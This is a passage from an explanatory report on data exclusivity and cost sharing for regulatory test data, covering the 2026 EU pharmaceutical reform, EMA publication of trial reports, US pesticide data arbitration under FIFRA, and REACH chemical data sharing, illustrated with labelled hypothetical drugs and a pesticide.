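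Europe applies the same periods to ordinary drugs and biologics, whereas American law gives ordinary drugs five years and biologics twelve. The time a regulator needs to review a generic also matters less in Europe, because the review takes place during the two years of market protection.

In Europe, a company cannot start a new period of data protection by introducing a new dose or form of its drug, because the period runs from the first approval. In the United States, it could get three more years for such a change if it had to run new trials in people. The European rule gives companies less reason to make minor changes just to gain protection, but it also gives them no reward for testing a form that patients would find much easier to take.

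### What the reform changes

The European Commission proposed the reform in April 2023. According to Loyens & Loeff's *EU Pharma Package Approved* (2026), the Council of the European Union adopted it on 28 September 2026 and the European Parliament on 25 November. Infosalus' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica* reports that the Official Journal published it on 3 December. RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026) gives 23 December as the date of entry into force. Most of the new rules apply 24 months later.

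Bird & Bird's *EU Pharma Package* (2026) notes that a drug keeps the old periods if its originator files for approval before the new rules start to apply. A drug whose originator files in early 2029 might be approved in 2030, so the shorter standard period will not speed generics to market until about 2039.

| Years of protection | Current rules | Commission's 2023 proposal | Final rules |
|---|---|---|---|
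| Standard data exclusivity | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Standard market protection | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Standard total | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Maximum total, without a voucher | 11 | 12 | 11 |

The Commission wanted to give two extra years of data protection to companies that supplied their drug in every EU country where it had approval, but that condition was dropped. The Council of the European Union's compromise text of 24 February 2026, *Directive on the Union code relating to medicinal products for human use* (2026), sets out the remaining conditions in detail. Arthur Cox's *EU Pharma Package* (2026) confirms that the final legislation keeps the framework agreed earlier.

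An originator can earn one extra year of market protection in any of these ways:

- Its drug meets an unmet medical need. The disease must be life-threatening or severely debilitating, and either no authorised drug exists for it or the new one is a clinically relevant improvement.
- Its drug has a new active ingredient, its trials compare the drug with a relevant existing treatment, and it applies in the EU first or within 90 days of applying elsewhere.
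- Its drug has a new active ingredient, its trials make the same kind of comparison, and it tests whether the drug works in more than one EU country.
- Its drug has a new active ingredient and a comparative trial is impossible or inappropriate, but the company both applies early and runs its trials in more than one EU country.

A company that qualifies in several ways still gets only one extra year. It can earn another for a new use with a significant clinical benefit, as it can today. All these extensions lengthen market protection, so rivals may still apply after eight years and have their copies ready when it ends.

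The reform also suspends both kinds of protection for a company that receives a compulsory licence to make the drug, but only for as long as the licence lasts and only where it applies. The suspension meets one of Diependaele and colleagues' objections, that most versions of data exclusivity have no exception for public emergencies. Without such an exception, a licence to use a patent is of little value in an emergency because the regulator still may not approve the copy.

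### Paying for comparisons between drugs

Regulators often approve a drug because it works better than a placebo. Doctors also need to know whether it works better than the treatment their patients already take. An originator has good reason not to find out, because insurers may refuse to pay more for a new drug that turns out to be no better. The extra year of protection gives the originator a reason to run the comparison despite that risk.

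Testing a new drug against an existing one can cost much more than testing it against a placebo. Suppose velotrine, the hypothetical drug with no patent, helps 60% of patients, an existing drug helps 50%, and a placebo helps 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, a trial against placebo needs about 80 patients, while one against the existing drug needs about 770. At the average cost per phase 3 participant in the study by Sertkaya and colleagues, the larger trial would cost almost $100 million more.

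If velotrine earns $80 million a year in Europe, a tenth year of protection is worth about $31 million on the day of approval, at a required return of 10% a year. The company would not run the larger trial just to gain that year. A drug would have to earn about $250 million a year for the extra year to cover the trial's cost. The company can make the comparison cheaper by showing only that its drug is not much worse than the existing one. Such a trial may need fewer patients, but doctors learn less from it.

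An originator whose drug is approved can get the extra year even if the drug does no better than the existing one in the comparison. This avoids one weakness of the payment in the waiting game between Aster and Birch, which rewarded only successes.

A comparative trial earns a company extra protection only if the company also applies early in the EU or tests the drug in more than one EU country. Early applications could give European patients earlier access. Doctors may learn no more from a trial in two countries than from an equally large trial in one, so that option is closer to industrial policy than to a reward for evidence. The Commission had proposed six months of extra protection for a comparative trial without either condition.

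A drug for an unmet need gets the extra year whether or not its originator runs a comparative trial. The originator has to show an improvement over other treatments only if any exist, and doing so will often require a comparison. The rule is stricter for conditional approvals, which regulators grant on early evidence while further trials continue. The originator then gets the extra year only if the drug receives full approval within four years, and some of these drugs also need comparative trials where possible.

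### Two drugs under the old and new rules

Suppose regulators approve two drugs, velotrine and pelmarin, on 1 March 2030. Velotrine treats a painful but not dangerous disease. Its originator tested it only against placebo and applied in the EU eight months after applying in the United States. Pelmarin treats a fatal lung disease for which no authorised drug exists. In 2035 its originator also wins approval for a second lung disease, for which pelmarin offers a significant benefit over existing treatments.

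| | Velotrine | Pelmarin |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals may apply, old and new rules | 1 March 2038 | 1 March 2038 |
| Rivals may sell, old rules | 1 March 2040 | 1 March 2041 |
| Rivals may sell, new rules | 1 March 2039 | 1 March 2041 |

Pelmarin gets one year for the unmet need and another for the second disease, which brings it to the same eleven years as before. Velotrine loses a year. Its originator could have kept that year either by comparing velotrine with an existing drug and applying in the EU within 90 days of the American application, or by filing the European application in November 2028, before the new rules began to apply.

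Velotrine's remaining year of market protection may add very little to its eight years of data exclusivity. If regulators take a year to review the generic, they will approve it on 1 March 2039, the day it may first go on sale. Data exclusivity alone would have kept it off the market just as long. The market protection delays the generic only if the review takes less than a year.

The lost year costs velotrine's originator $80 million, but the money would have arrived ten years after approval. At a 10% required return, nine years of earnings are worth $461 million on the day of approval and ten years are worth $492 million. Both exceed the $400 million cost of the trials, so the company would still run them. The change might stop a company from testing a drug whose expected earnings only just cover the cost of its trials.

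The reform will make little difference to many originators, because their patents last longer than either period. An extra year of protection for running a comparative trial is also worth nothing to a company whose patent will outlast it. The reform matters more for drugs that took a long time to develop or never had a strong patent.

### Antibiotics, old drugs and children

The reform includes a voucher for companies that develop important new antimicrobials, such as antibiotics. The voucher adds one year of data exclusivity to a single drug. The company can use it on the antimicrobial or another of its products, or sell it once to another company. According to Mondaq's *A New Era For EU Pharma* (2026), a drug with a voucher can have at most twelve years of protection.

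The American GAIN Act gave antibiotics five more years of exclusivity, which is worth little if doctors hold a new antibiotic in reserve and hardly anyone buys it. A voucher is worth more because it can protect another drug with much higher sales. The cost falls on the patients and insurers who pay for that drug, which is unrelated to infections. If generics would have saved them €200 million in the extra year, the voucher costs them €200 million, however much the antibiotic's trials cost. The company that developed the antibiotic receives only part of this money if it sells the voucher.

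For this reason the law limits the scheme to 15 years or five vouchers, whichever comes first. It also sets a sales limit of €490 million a year, but lawyers describe this limit differently. Arthur Cox reports that it applies only when a company uses the voucher in the fifth or sixth year of a drug's data exclusivity. The National Law Review (2026) reports that a company can use a voucher on another product only in those two years, subject to the limit. Arthur Cox's reading would let a company avoid the limit by using the voucher earlier.

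Under a new rule for old drugs, a company that shows a significant clinical benefit in a new use can receive four years of data exclusivity for that use, if the drug has never had such protection or was first approved at least 25 years ago. Each drug can qualify only once. The rule would not have made the kidney stone trials profitable even if it had existed when velotrine's patent expired. The company expected only $2 million a year from that use because doctors could still prescribe the cheap generic, so four years would have brought in $8 million, against trial costs of $60 million.

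The reform cuts the separate market exclusivity for rare-disease drugs from ten years to nine, according to Mondaq's *Final Text Of The Reform To The EU Regulatory Framework* (2026). A breakthrough for a disease with no treatment can get eleven years. A drug whose active ingredient has long been in established medical use gets only four. This shorter period makes sense given the American case of Colcrys, a brand of colchicine that got seven years of orphan exclusivity for a use doctors already knew.

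Companies that test a drug in children can get a six-month extension of the European certificate that lengthens drug patents. As with the American extension, they can get it even if the studies do not lead to an approved use in children, as long as the results appear in the drug's official product information. If a company has benefited from such rewards and later wants to stop selling the drug, it must transfer its approval to another company or let one rely on its trial file, so the evidence can still be used.

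### How companies and consumers reacted

Two days after the Parliament's vote, Barrie (2026) reported in *EU’s new pharma package an “opportunity missed” industry says* that the industry was disappointed. Originators had fought hardest against the six-year period in the Commission's proposal, and they succeeded. They also kept the eleven-year maximum, but they are no longer certain of ten years. They must now plan their trials before knowing whether regulators will accept the comparison or recognise an unmet need. The National Law Review warns that a refusal to recognise an unmet need could also weaken a company's position in price negotiations.

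The reform shortens the standard period and also helps generic makers by letting them do more preparatory work before an originator's patent expires. They can apply for approval, negotiate prices with health services and bid for contracts, so that they can start selling soon after the patent ends. Medicines for Europe, their trade association, had opposed the vouchers because generic makers plan launches years ahead and cannot know whether an originator will buy an extra year.

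Consumer groups cared most about supply. Companies often launch a drug late, or not at all, in smaller and poorer EU countries. The reform lets a country ask an originator to supply its market. A company that fails to do so within three years may lose a year of market protection in that country, according to *Better shortage prevention and timelier access to medicines* by BEUC, the European consumer organisation. The National Law Review adds that regulators could then start assessing generics from the sixth year of data exclusivity.

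This threat is weaker than the Commission's original plan, which would have made two years of EU-wide protection depend on supply. A company that doesn't supply a small country now risks a year of sales only in that country, where it had already chosen not to sell. It may still care, because a low generic price in one country can affect what other countries agree to pay.

### Reading the reports

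People who lack the trial reports cannot check an originator's claims, however long its protection lasts. The EU's eight years of data exclusivity stop another applicant from referring to the originator's data to get approval, but leave the EMA free to publish the data. Ora de Sibiu's *Parlamentul European a aprobat definitiv reforma farmaceutică a UE* (2026) overstates this protection by describing it, as the Parliament's announcement does, as a period when other companies cannot have access to the data.

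The EMA decided in 2014 to publish the clinical reports in applications it received from January 2015. A company's report on a trial can run to thousands of pages and covers the trial plan, statistical methods, results and side effects, while a journal article usually summarises the trial in about ten pages. The agency publishes these reports whether it recommends the drug, rejects it or the company withdraws its application. It first removes details that could identify patients and any commercial information it agrees is confidential. It does not publish individual patients' records.

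In the first year, to October 2017, the EMA published reports on 50 medicines, totaling about 1.3 million pages. It stopped publishing new ones in 2018 as it prepared to move from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. It made an exception for COVID-19 medicines in 2020 and resumed publication for drugs with new ingredients in September 2023. So for almost five years, the EMA did not publish the trial reports for most new drugs that reached European patients. Researchers could still request the reports one at a time, but they had to know what to ask for and then wait.

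Anyone who registers with the EMA can read the reports on screen. People who identify themselves can download them for academic or other non-commercial research. The terms of use forbid both groups from using a report to support an application to sell a drug anywhere in the world.

Inside the EU these terms add little to data exclusivity. A generic maker that has downloaded all of velotrine's reports still cannot apply for eight years. After that it doesn't need the reports, because the regulator can consult the originator's file. The terms matter more outside the EU. Bincoletto (2024), in *Protecting clinical trial data with data exclusivity*, notes that most members of the World Trade Organization have no data exclusivity. A company could print a European report and submit it in one of those countries. The EMA could enforce its terms only if it found out about the submission, and the foreign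 regulator never agreed to them.

Bincoletto also argues that data exclusivity restricts access to data and so conflicts with open science. That criticism was fair when regulators kept the reports confidential, but an originator with exclusivity can let a university search its data for side effects without helping a generic maker enter the market sooner.

The originator can still lose from publication, because a rival developing its own drug can learn from the report which doses failed, which patients responded and what evidence satisfied the regulator. Patients benefit if the rival designs better trials as a result, but the originator gets no payment.

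### Two companies that went to court

PTC Therapeutics sells Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys muscle. Another drug company used the EU's rules on public access to documents to ask the EMA for the report of a Translarna trial. The EMA agreed to release it with some passages removed, and PTC sued to keep the whole report confidential. MSD's animal health business brought a similar case over toxicology reports on Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for dogs.

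Both companies wanted the courts to presume that such reports are confidential. Gerard Hogan, the advocate general who advised the European Court of Justice, agreed with them in September 2019, but the court dismissed both appeals in January 2020. It held that the EMA does not have to presume confidentiality. A company that objects to disclosure has to point to particular passages and explain how their release would foreseeably harm it, and a general fear that rivals will misuse the report is not enough.

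The cases concerned individual requests, but a general presumption of confidentiality would also have made it hard to defend the EMA's policy of publishing reports without waiting for a request. PTC's case is also relevant to whether exclusivity can replace secrecy, because PTC sued to keep the report confidential even though Translarna had market exclusivity as an orphan drug.

### What outside researchers found

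Full trial reports contain results that are never published in journals. Wieseler, Wolfram and colleagues (2013), in *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes*, examined 101 trials for which they had the company's full report. These reports gave complete information on 86% of the outcomes that matter to patients, such as symptoms and deaths, while journal articles and public trial registers together did so for only 39%.

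The best-known outside analysis of such reports concerns the flu drug Tamiflu (oseltamivir). Governments stockpiled it because they expected it to prevent serious complications, and Britain spent £424 million. The evidence for that benefit came largely from trials that its manufacturer, Roche, had not published in full. Jefferson, Jones and colleagues spent years obtaining the full reports from the EMA and Roche. In *Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children* (2014), they found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3 and caused nausea and vomiting. They found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital.

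Dobson, Whitley and colleagues (2015), funded by a foundation that had received a grant from Roche, reached a more favourable conclusion in *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults*. They had individual patient records, so they could look separately at adults who actually had influenza. In this group, 0.6% of those on the drug went to hospital, compared with 1.7% of those on placebo. The EMA does not publish such records, so people who have only its reports could not repeat this analysis.

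The argument about Tamiflu continued, but the disagreement improved it because both sides could point to results that others could examine. The disagreement arose roughly five years after the 2009 flu pandemic, for which many governments had bought the drug. Jefferson and colleagues obtained their reports through requests and a long public campaign. Routine publication could have given them the EMA's reports soon after approval.

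### Trials that lead to no product

Data exclusivity starts when a regulator approves a drug, so a company whose drug fails gets no protection for its trial data. Yet the results of those trials can save other companies the cost of testing similar compounds and can spare trial volunteers a danger the first company already discovered.

The lorcainide trial shows how leaving results unpublished can harm patients. In 1980 British doctors gave about 100 patients with suspected heart attacks either lorcainide, a heart rhythm drug, or a placebo. Nine patients on lorcainide died, compared with one on placebo. The researchers thought the difference might be due to chance, and the manufacturer abandoned the drug for commercial reasons. The results did not appear until 1993, when Cowley, Skene and colleagues published them in *The effect of lorcainide on arrhythmias and survival*. By then a large American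 trial had shown that related drugs, which doctors were widely prescribing after heart attacks, increased deaths. Cowley and colleagues thought that earlier publication might have given a warning.

Some trials of approved drugs also remain unpublished, since an originator can benefit from exclusivity without publishing all its results. Eyding, Lelgemann and colleagues (2010), in *Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression*, found that the manufacturer of this antidepressant had not published data on 74% of the patients in its trials. The full data showed that reboxetine worked no better than a placebo and caused more harm.

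European law therefore has a separate duty to report. The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, which has applied since January 2022, requires sponsors to submit a summary of results within a year of a trial's end, whatever the outcome. Earlier rules set the same limit, but *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) found results for only 49.5% of 7,274 trials that were due to report. Companies had reported results for 68.1% of their trials, compared with 11.0% for non-commercial sponsors such as universities and hospitals.

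Commercial secrecy cannot explain that gap, because the sponsors with the least to gain from hiding results had the worse reporting record. Many of them probably lacked staff for the paperwork and did not expect a penalty. A duty to report works only if someone checks compliance and punishes failure, and the regulation leaves penalties to each EU country.

Even if every company complied, they could still disclose less about drugs they drop before applying for approval. For those drugs, the regulation requires only the summary. A company must submit the full trial report only after it has applied, whether or not the application succeeds. Another company with a similar compound would therefore learn that a dropped drug had failed, but might not learn which dose caused harm or which patients were harmed.

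## Pesticides and chemicals, where rivals may rely on data if they pay

Under the US Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), the maker of a new pesticide can stop rivals from relying on its test data for ten years. After that, rivals may rely on the data if they offer to pay, and an arbitrator sets the price if the companies cannot agree. FIFRA also lets the public see the test results. REACH, the European Union's chemicals law, has no exclusive period, so companies share the cost of tests from the start.

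### How the American system works

A company must register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling it, and must support its application with studies of the product's effects on people and the environment. A follow-on applicant can run its own studies or cite ones the agency already holds. EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* (2021) sets out the requirements for citing them.

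| Studies | What the follow-on applicant needs | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Studies that supported a new active ingredient or a new combination of ingredients | The originator's written permission | 10 years from the first registration |
| Other studies that support a registration, and those above once the 10 years are over | An offer to pay the originator | 15 years from the date the originator submitted the study |
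| Older studies, published literature and government research | Neither | No limit |

Suppose a company submits its studies of mordrel, a hypothetical new weedkiller, on 1 March 2010, and the EPA registers the product two years later. Rivals need the company's permission to rely on the studies until 1 March 2022. From then until 1 March 2025, they can rely on the studies without permission if they offer to pay. The fifteen-year period in the U.S. Code then ends, and reliance becomes free. The paid period lasts three years instead of five because the EPA spent two years reviewing the application.

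The originator can extend the exclusive period by registering mordrel for minor uses, such as on crops that few farmers grow. Every three minor uses add one year, up to three years, if the company registers them within seven years of the first registration. Each use must meet a further condition, for example that farmers lack enough effective alternatives. With nine such uses, mordrel's exclusive period would last until 1 March 2025, and rivals would never have to pay for the original studies. The EPA can shorten or end the extension if the company does not sell the product for those uses.

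A company can also earn ten years of exclusive use for studies that relate only to a new minor use of an old pesticide. This reward is worth more than it would be for an old drug. Doctors may prescribe a cheap generic for a use that another company tested, but American law generally forbids farmers from using a pesticide on a crop that its label does not list.

Suppose a rival wants to rely on mordrel's studies in 2022. It sends the originator an offer to pay, which need not name a sum, and certifies to the EPA that it has. The EPA can then register the rival's product while the companies are still arguing about the price, and the U.S. Code forbids it to delay registration for that reason. If they have not agreed after 90 days, either company can ask the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service to appoint an arbitrator, whose fees they split equally. A court can overturn the arbitrator's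 decision only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct. A rival that refuses to take part or to pay can lose its registration, and an originator that refuses to take part loses its right to payment.

The EPA sometimes demands new tests of a pesticide that is already on sale. If several companies sell the same ingredient, they can run the tests together or split the cost, with arbitration if they disagree. Companies call the results defensive data because they need them to keep their registrations. The results carry no exclusive right, so a company that runs the tests cannot use them to drive the others off the market. The maker of Colcrys did drive out other sellers of colchicine, because the FDA removed the older versions.

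### Why Congress chose both rights

Congress first required payment for pesticide data in 1972. *Determining Compensation for Subsequent Use of Test Data Under FIFRA* (Coil, 1986) describes how that attempt failed. The 1972 law let the EPA rely on one company's data to register another company's product in return for "reasonable compensation". But if a company marked its data as trade secrets, the EPA could neither publish them nor rely on them without the company's consent. The agency argued that safety tests were not trade secrets, but courts disagreed. Rivals could seldom use the system because so much of the data was off limits.

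When Congress revised the law in 1978, the large manufacturers wanted twelve years of exclusive use. They argued that rivals who paid a share of the testing costs would contribute nothing towards the products that failed. Smaller manufacturers preferred a right to payment, with the total based on one and a half times the original testing cost or the cost of repeating the tests, whichever was lower. They later accepted ten years of exclusive use in exchange for shared costs on defensive data. The EPA and the Department of Justice opposed the deal because they thought exclusive use would keep small companies out of the market. A House subcommittee chose exclusive use over a ten-year right to payment by six votes to five.

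The final law limited exclusive use to new ingredients. Senator Patrick Leahy, who helped negotiate it, argued this would do little harm to competition because patents on most of these ingredients would last longer than ten years. He seems to have been roughly right about some products, such as the herbicide butylate. Its maker patented it in 1959 and registered it in 1968, and the patent expired in 1976, so ten years of exclusive use would have kept rivals away for only two more years. But Coil cites a Supreme Court estimate that a pesticide can take 14 to 22 years to develop. Patents then lasted 17 years, so a slowly developed product could reach the market with little or no patent protection left, and ten years of exclusive use would make a large difference.

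### Published, but not free to use

The 1978 law also ended secrecy for most safety tests. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection of trade secrets and other information*, still in force in February 2026, the public can obtain the methods and results of any test on a registered pesticide, including tests of its effects on people, wildlife and soil. Details of how a company makes the product generally stay secret, unless the EPA has to disclose them to protect people or the environment from an unreasonable risk.

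A scientist can therefore check mordrel's studies in 2015, while a rival still needs permission to rely on them. But FIFRA can stop a rival only from using the studies to win an American registration, so a company could submit them in a country that does not protect them. For this reason, the statute forbids the EPA from knowingly giving the studies to employees or agents of foreign or multinational pesticide producers, according to the text published by FindLaw. People who request the studies must affirm that they will not pass them on to such a company. Like the European Medicines Agency's terms of use for drug trial reports, these rules do little once a competitor abroad has a copy.

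### When reliance takes a company's property

Monsanto, a large pesticide manufacturer, argued that the 1978 system was unconstitutional. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. Monsanto said its test data were property, and that the government took that property when it used the data to register a rival's product or disclosed the data to the public.

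In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court agreed that data can be property if they qualify as a trade secret under state law. But it held that using or disclosing the data is a taking only if the company had good reason to expect the government would not do so. The outcome therefore depended on the law in force when a company submitted its data.

| When the company submitted the data | What it could expect | Could reliance or disclosure be a taking? |
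|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | The law did not promise confidentiality | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The law promised to protect data the company had marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After 30 September 1978 | The law openly allowed disclosure and, on its terms, reliance | No |

Even for the middle period, the Court let the EPA use the data. It held that avoiding repeated tests and helping rivals enter the market served a public purpose. A company had to go to arbitration before it could claim any further compensation from the government.

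For data submitted after 1978, the Court reasoned that the company knew the terms and received permission to sell its pesticide in return. A company that refused the terms could not sell its product in the United States, so the choice was not entirely free. The Court later limited the argument in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), where it refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a comparable benefit and distinguished raisins from hazardous products such as pesticides.

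Monsanto's case suggests that a government should decide who may use safety data before it collects them, because a promise of secrecy can make it expensive to change the policy later. This may also matter for artificial intelligence (AI) developers that claim safety information as a trade secret.

Pesticide companies also objected to arbitration. They argued that Article III of the Constitution requires independent federal judges to decide one business's claim for money against another. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Thomas v. Union Carbide* (1985). It reasoned that the right to payment existed only because Congress had created it as part of a public programme for registering pesticides, so Congress could also decide how to settle the amount. The Court noted that judges could still intervene in cases of fraud or misconduct. It did not decide whether the law was unconstitutional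 for another reason, that it gave arbitrators too little guidance.

### Half the cost, or a share of the benefit

FIFRA does not specify how arbitrators should calculate the payment. They can charge the rival only a share of the testing costs, or add a charge for the profit it earns by entering the market sooner. The first award under the 1978 rules included both.

PPG Industries had relied on tests of butylate by its originator, Stauffer Chemical. The arbitrators put the cost of the relevant tests at $2.93 million and ordered PPG to pay half, or $1.465 million. They also found that PPG had entered the market about five years earlier than it could have with its own tests, so they ordered it to pay Stauffer 15 cents, adjusted for inflation, on every pound it sold for ten years. At the sales the arbitrators expected, this came to about $14 million, which would bring PPG's total payment to more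 than five times the full cost of the tests.

Coil thought this was a mistake. He believed Congress wanted companies to share the cost of tests so that small manufacturers could enter the market. A company that also has to pay for the value of early entry gains little from being allowed to rely on the data, so the payment works like an exclusive right. He suspected that PPG's size and its legal copying of Stauffer's labels had influenced the arbitrators.

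In *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Stauffer Chemical Co.* (1986), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia disagreed with Coil's reading of the law and rejected the argument that the award should be overturned because it went beyond testing costs. The 1972 law had required payment "for producing the test data", but Congress deleted those words in 1978, after the EPA had failed to devise a formula and the head of its pesticide office had testified, "We frankly don't know how to do it." The judge concluded that Congress had deliberately left the method to arbitrators and that the Constitution allowed this. The deletion is strong evidence against Coil's view that the law required a simple division of costs, although his warning about competition may still be right.

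Other arbitrators have based compensation more closely on what the studies cost. In the 1990s, Griffin relied on 118 studies by Cheminova to register products containing malathion, an insecticide that farmers had used since the 1950s. The arbitrators adjusted the cost of the studies for inflation and divided it almost equally between the two companies. Griffin owed about $13.3 million, or roughly $112,000 per study. It had asked to pay less because its market share was smaller, but the arbitrators reasoned that both companies had an equal opportunity to compete.

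This dispute was slow and expensive. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C.* (2002), the arbitration took about 18 months and included 11 days of hearings with 16 witnesses. By the time of the award in 2001, Griffin had been selling malathion for about three years. It then argued that no court could make it pay, because the only penalty was for the EPA to cancel its registration. The court ordered it to pay, partly because cancellation would have left Griffin with several years of sales based on Cheminova's data. JD Supra's *U.S. District Court Affirms FIFRA Arbitration Award* reports a later order against another company, Tagros, and a growing number of similar lawsuits.

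Companies can find it hard to agree even on how to divide the cost of defensive data. FMC wanted to split the cost of new tests on the insecticide ethion equally with Tricon, but Tricon wanted to divide it by market share. The arbitrators refused to choose either formula. They advised the companies to include interest and inflation. They also said that any division by market share should use future sales instead of past ones, and should count sales in foreign countries that accept an American registration. The companies then settled.

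### The payment for mordrel, calculated both ways

Suppose mordrel's original tests cost $20 million in today's money. Farmers buy 10 million pounds a year, and a seller makes $2 profit a pound before paying for data. A large rival would take 30% of the market and a small one 5%. Each can enter on 1 March 2022 and pay to rely on the tests, or wait three years and rely on them for free.

The table treats each rival as the only new competitor and excludes interest. The premium for early entry is 20 cents a pound for ten years.

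| | Large rival | Small rival |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from entering three years earlier | $18 million | $3 million |
| Payment: equal share of test costs | $10 million | $10 million |
| Payment: share of test costs by sales | $6 million | $1 million |
| Payment: equal share plus a premium for early entry | $16 million | $11 million |

The small rival enters early only if the arbitrators divide the cost by sales. If they divide it equally, the small rival waits, just as it would if exclusive use lasted three more years. The large rival can afford all three payments, but a premium of 30 cents instead of 20 would raise its bill to $19 million, and it would wait too.

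The example also casts doubt on how the arbitrators in Stauffer's case measured the benefit of early entry. They compared PPG's entry date with the date it could have finished its own tests. A rival of mordrel that needed five years to run its own tests would do better to wait three years and rely on the originator's for free. Paying therefore lets it enter only three years earlier, so a premium based on five years would be too high.

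The choice of formula matters much less for mordrel's originator, which has already earned $200 million in ten years of exclusive sales. The payments range from $1 million to $16 million. The case for a low payment is therefore strong when the originator has had a long exclusive period. It is also strong for defensive data, because the EPA can order companies to run those tests even if they expect no profit from them. The case is weaker for voluntary tests with no exclusive period, because a company will run them only if it expects a large enough payment. In Aster and Birch's model, that payment had to exceed the company's loss from being copied.

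### European chemicals law

Under REACH, the chemicals regulation the EU adopted in 2006, companies that make or import at least one tonne of a chemical a year generally have to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Larger quantities require more information about hazards. Many of these chemicals had been on sale for decades, and several companies made each one. Giving exclusive rights to the first company to test a chemical could have forced the others to stop selling it.

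Companies that register the same chemical therefore make a joint submission, in which one of them files most of the hazard data for the group. A company can file some of its data separately if sharing would be disproportionately expensive or reveal sensitive business information, or if it disagrees with the choice of studies, but it remains part of the joint registration.

A newcomer must ask ECHA whether anyone has already registered the chemical. If an earlier company has tested it on vertebrate animals, the newcomer may not repeat the test and must request the results. For other tests, it can request the results or run its own. FIFRA does not ban repeated animal tests, and relies on the lower cost of sharing to discourage them.

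REACH requires the companies to set the price in a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way. A newcomer pays only for the information it needs for its own registration. Under rules the European Commission adopted in 2016, the companies must itemise their costs and plan for refunds when others join. If they cannot agree how to divide the costs, each pays an equal share.

Suppose five companies have each paid €4 million for a €20 million set of tests. A sixth company that needs all the results pays €3.33 million, and the other five each get back about €670,000. They receive no premium for having financed the tests first and borne the risk that nobody else would join.

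If the newcomer and the earlier companies cannot agree, the newcomer can take the dispute to ECHA, which examines whether each side made every effort to reach a fair agreement. The agency can then allow the newcomer to refer to the data. It can ask for proof that the newcomer has paid a share of the costs, whereas under FIFRA an offer to pay is enough for registration. ECHA does not arbitrate the final price. The earlier companies have to claim any remaining amount in a national court, which may be a poor remedy when the sum is small or the newcomer is in another country.

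The right to payment lasts twelve years from when a company submitted the study summary to ECHA. Companies had until the end of November 2010 to register many of the chemicals they made in the largest quantities, so newcomers have been able to use those summaries for free since the end of November 2022. The last deadline for chemicals already on the market was 31 May 2018, so summaries that companies submitted just before it will become free in May 2030.

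### The same idea for drug trials

Some critics of data exclusivity have proposed a similar arrangement for drugs. Rius Sanjuan, Love and Weissman (2006) did so in *Protection of Pharmaceutical Test Data*, written for Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for wider access to medicines. They would prefer no special rights over trial data. But they expected many countries would have to offer something in trade talks with the United States and the European Union, and thought a right to payment would do less harm than an exclusive right.

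Rius Sanjuan and colleagues propose letting a generic maker rely on the originator's trials from the day the drug is first registered anywhere in the world. The generic maker would contribute to the cost of the trials for up to five years. The originator would have to disclose that cost and have it independently verified, which would also help settle how much drug trials cost. A government relying on the data for non-commercial purposes would pay nothing.

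Under one proposal, a generic maker's contribution could be calculated in two ways. It could pay a share of the trial costs equal to its share of the world market. If the trials cost $50 million and the company has 0.1% of world sales, it would pay $10,000 a year for five years. Or it could pay a royalty, by default 4% of its sales.

Velotrine, again without a patent, shows how much depends on the method. Its originator has $400 million of trial costs to recover and earns $80 million a year until generics arrive after one year. Suppose every country that uses velotrine adopts the proposal and the right to payment ends five years after approval.

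If generic makers share the full $400 million, the cost for each year is $80 million. Spread over all the courses patients buy, that is about $1,000 a course, so generics cost $1,100, the same as the original. The originator earns $80 million a year from these contributions and its own sales. With the first year's earnings, it recovers exactly $400 million, ignoring interest. The price patients pay doesn't fall for five years. It then drops to $100, a year sooner than under American data exclusivity.

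Velotrine is an awkward case because its sales are only just large enough to pay for its trials. If ten times as many patients needed it, the contribution would be about $81 a course and the price about $181. A right to payment therefore saves patients the most on drugs whose sales are far larger than needed to pay for their trials.

The allowance for failed trials matters just as much. If velotrine's own trials cost $100 million and the other $300 million went on failures, dividing only the cost of its own trials would lower the price to about $309. But the originator would then recover only $160 million of its $400 million in five years, so it would not run the trials. Pesticide companies made the same objection in the 1970s. Rius Sanjuan and colleagues accept it in their model law, which adjusts costs for typical success rates in each phase of trials. This adjustment would create new disputes,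 because a small change in the assumed success rate could change the bill by millions of dollars.

Rius Sanjuan and colleagues recommend a royalty partly because it would be much simpler. But a 4% royalty on a generic that sells for about $100 a course is only $4. If every country used this method, Velotrine's originator would receive less than $2 million in four years. The proposal is easier to defend for a few developing countries, whose sales have little effect on whether the originator runs trials. If the United States and Europe adopted it too, few companies would test a drug that lacked a patent.

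Small generic makers would be better off with either method than with the equal shares in Cheminova's case, since payments under both depend on sales. Their legal costs could still exceed the payment. Rius Sanjuan and colleagues reply that countries could use simple rules and forbid most appeals, as FIFRA does. Even under FIFRA, though, Griffin fought over the size of the bill for 18 months and then went to court over whether it had to pay at all. A fixed royalty would leave less to argue about, but would often be too high or too low for a particular drug.

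In *Rethinking the Role of Clinical Trial Data in International Intellectual Property Law*, the legal scholar Jerome Reichman (2009) describes cost sharing for drug trials as a missed opportunity. He notes that an early American proposal included a right to compensation instead of exclusivity. He doubts that a company's spending on trials justifies a patent-like right, especially when the company can also have a patent.

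Reichman nevertheless prefers to treat trials as a public good, funded by government and run by qualified independent scientists, because a company that pays for a trial has an incentive to present the results too favourably. He cites a review of trials comparing antipsychotic drugs with each other, in which 90% of company-sponsored trials favoured the sponsor's drug. The figure may partly reflect companies choosing comparisons they expected to win, so it does not prove that they distorted the results.

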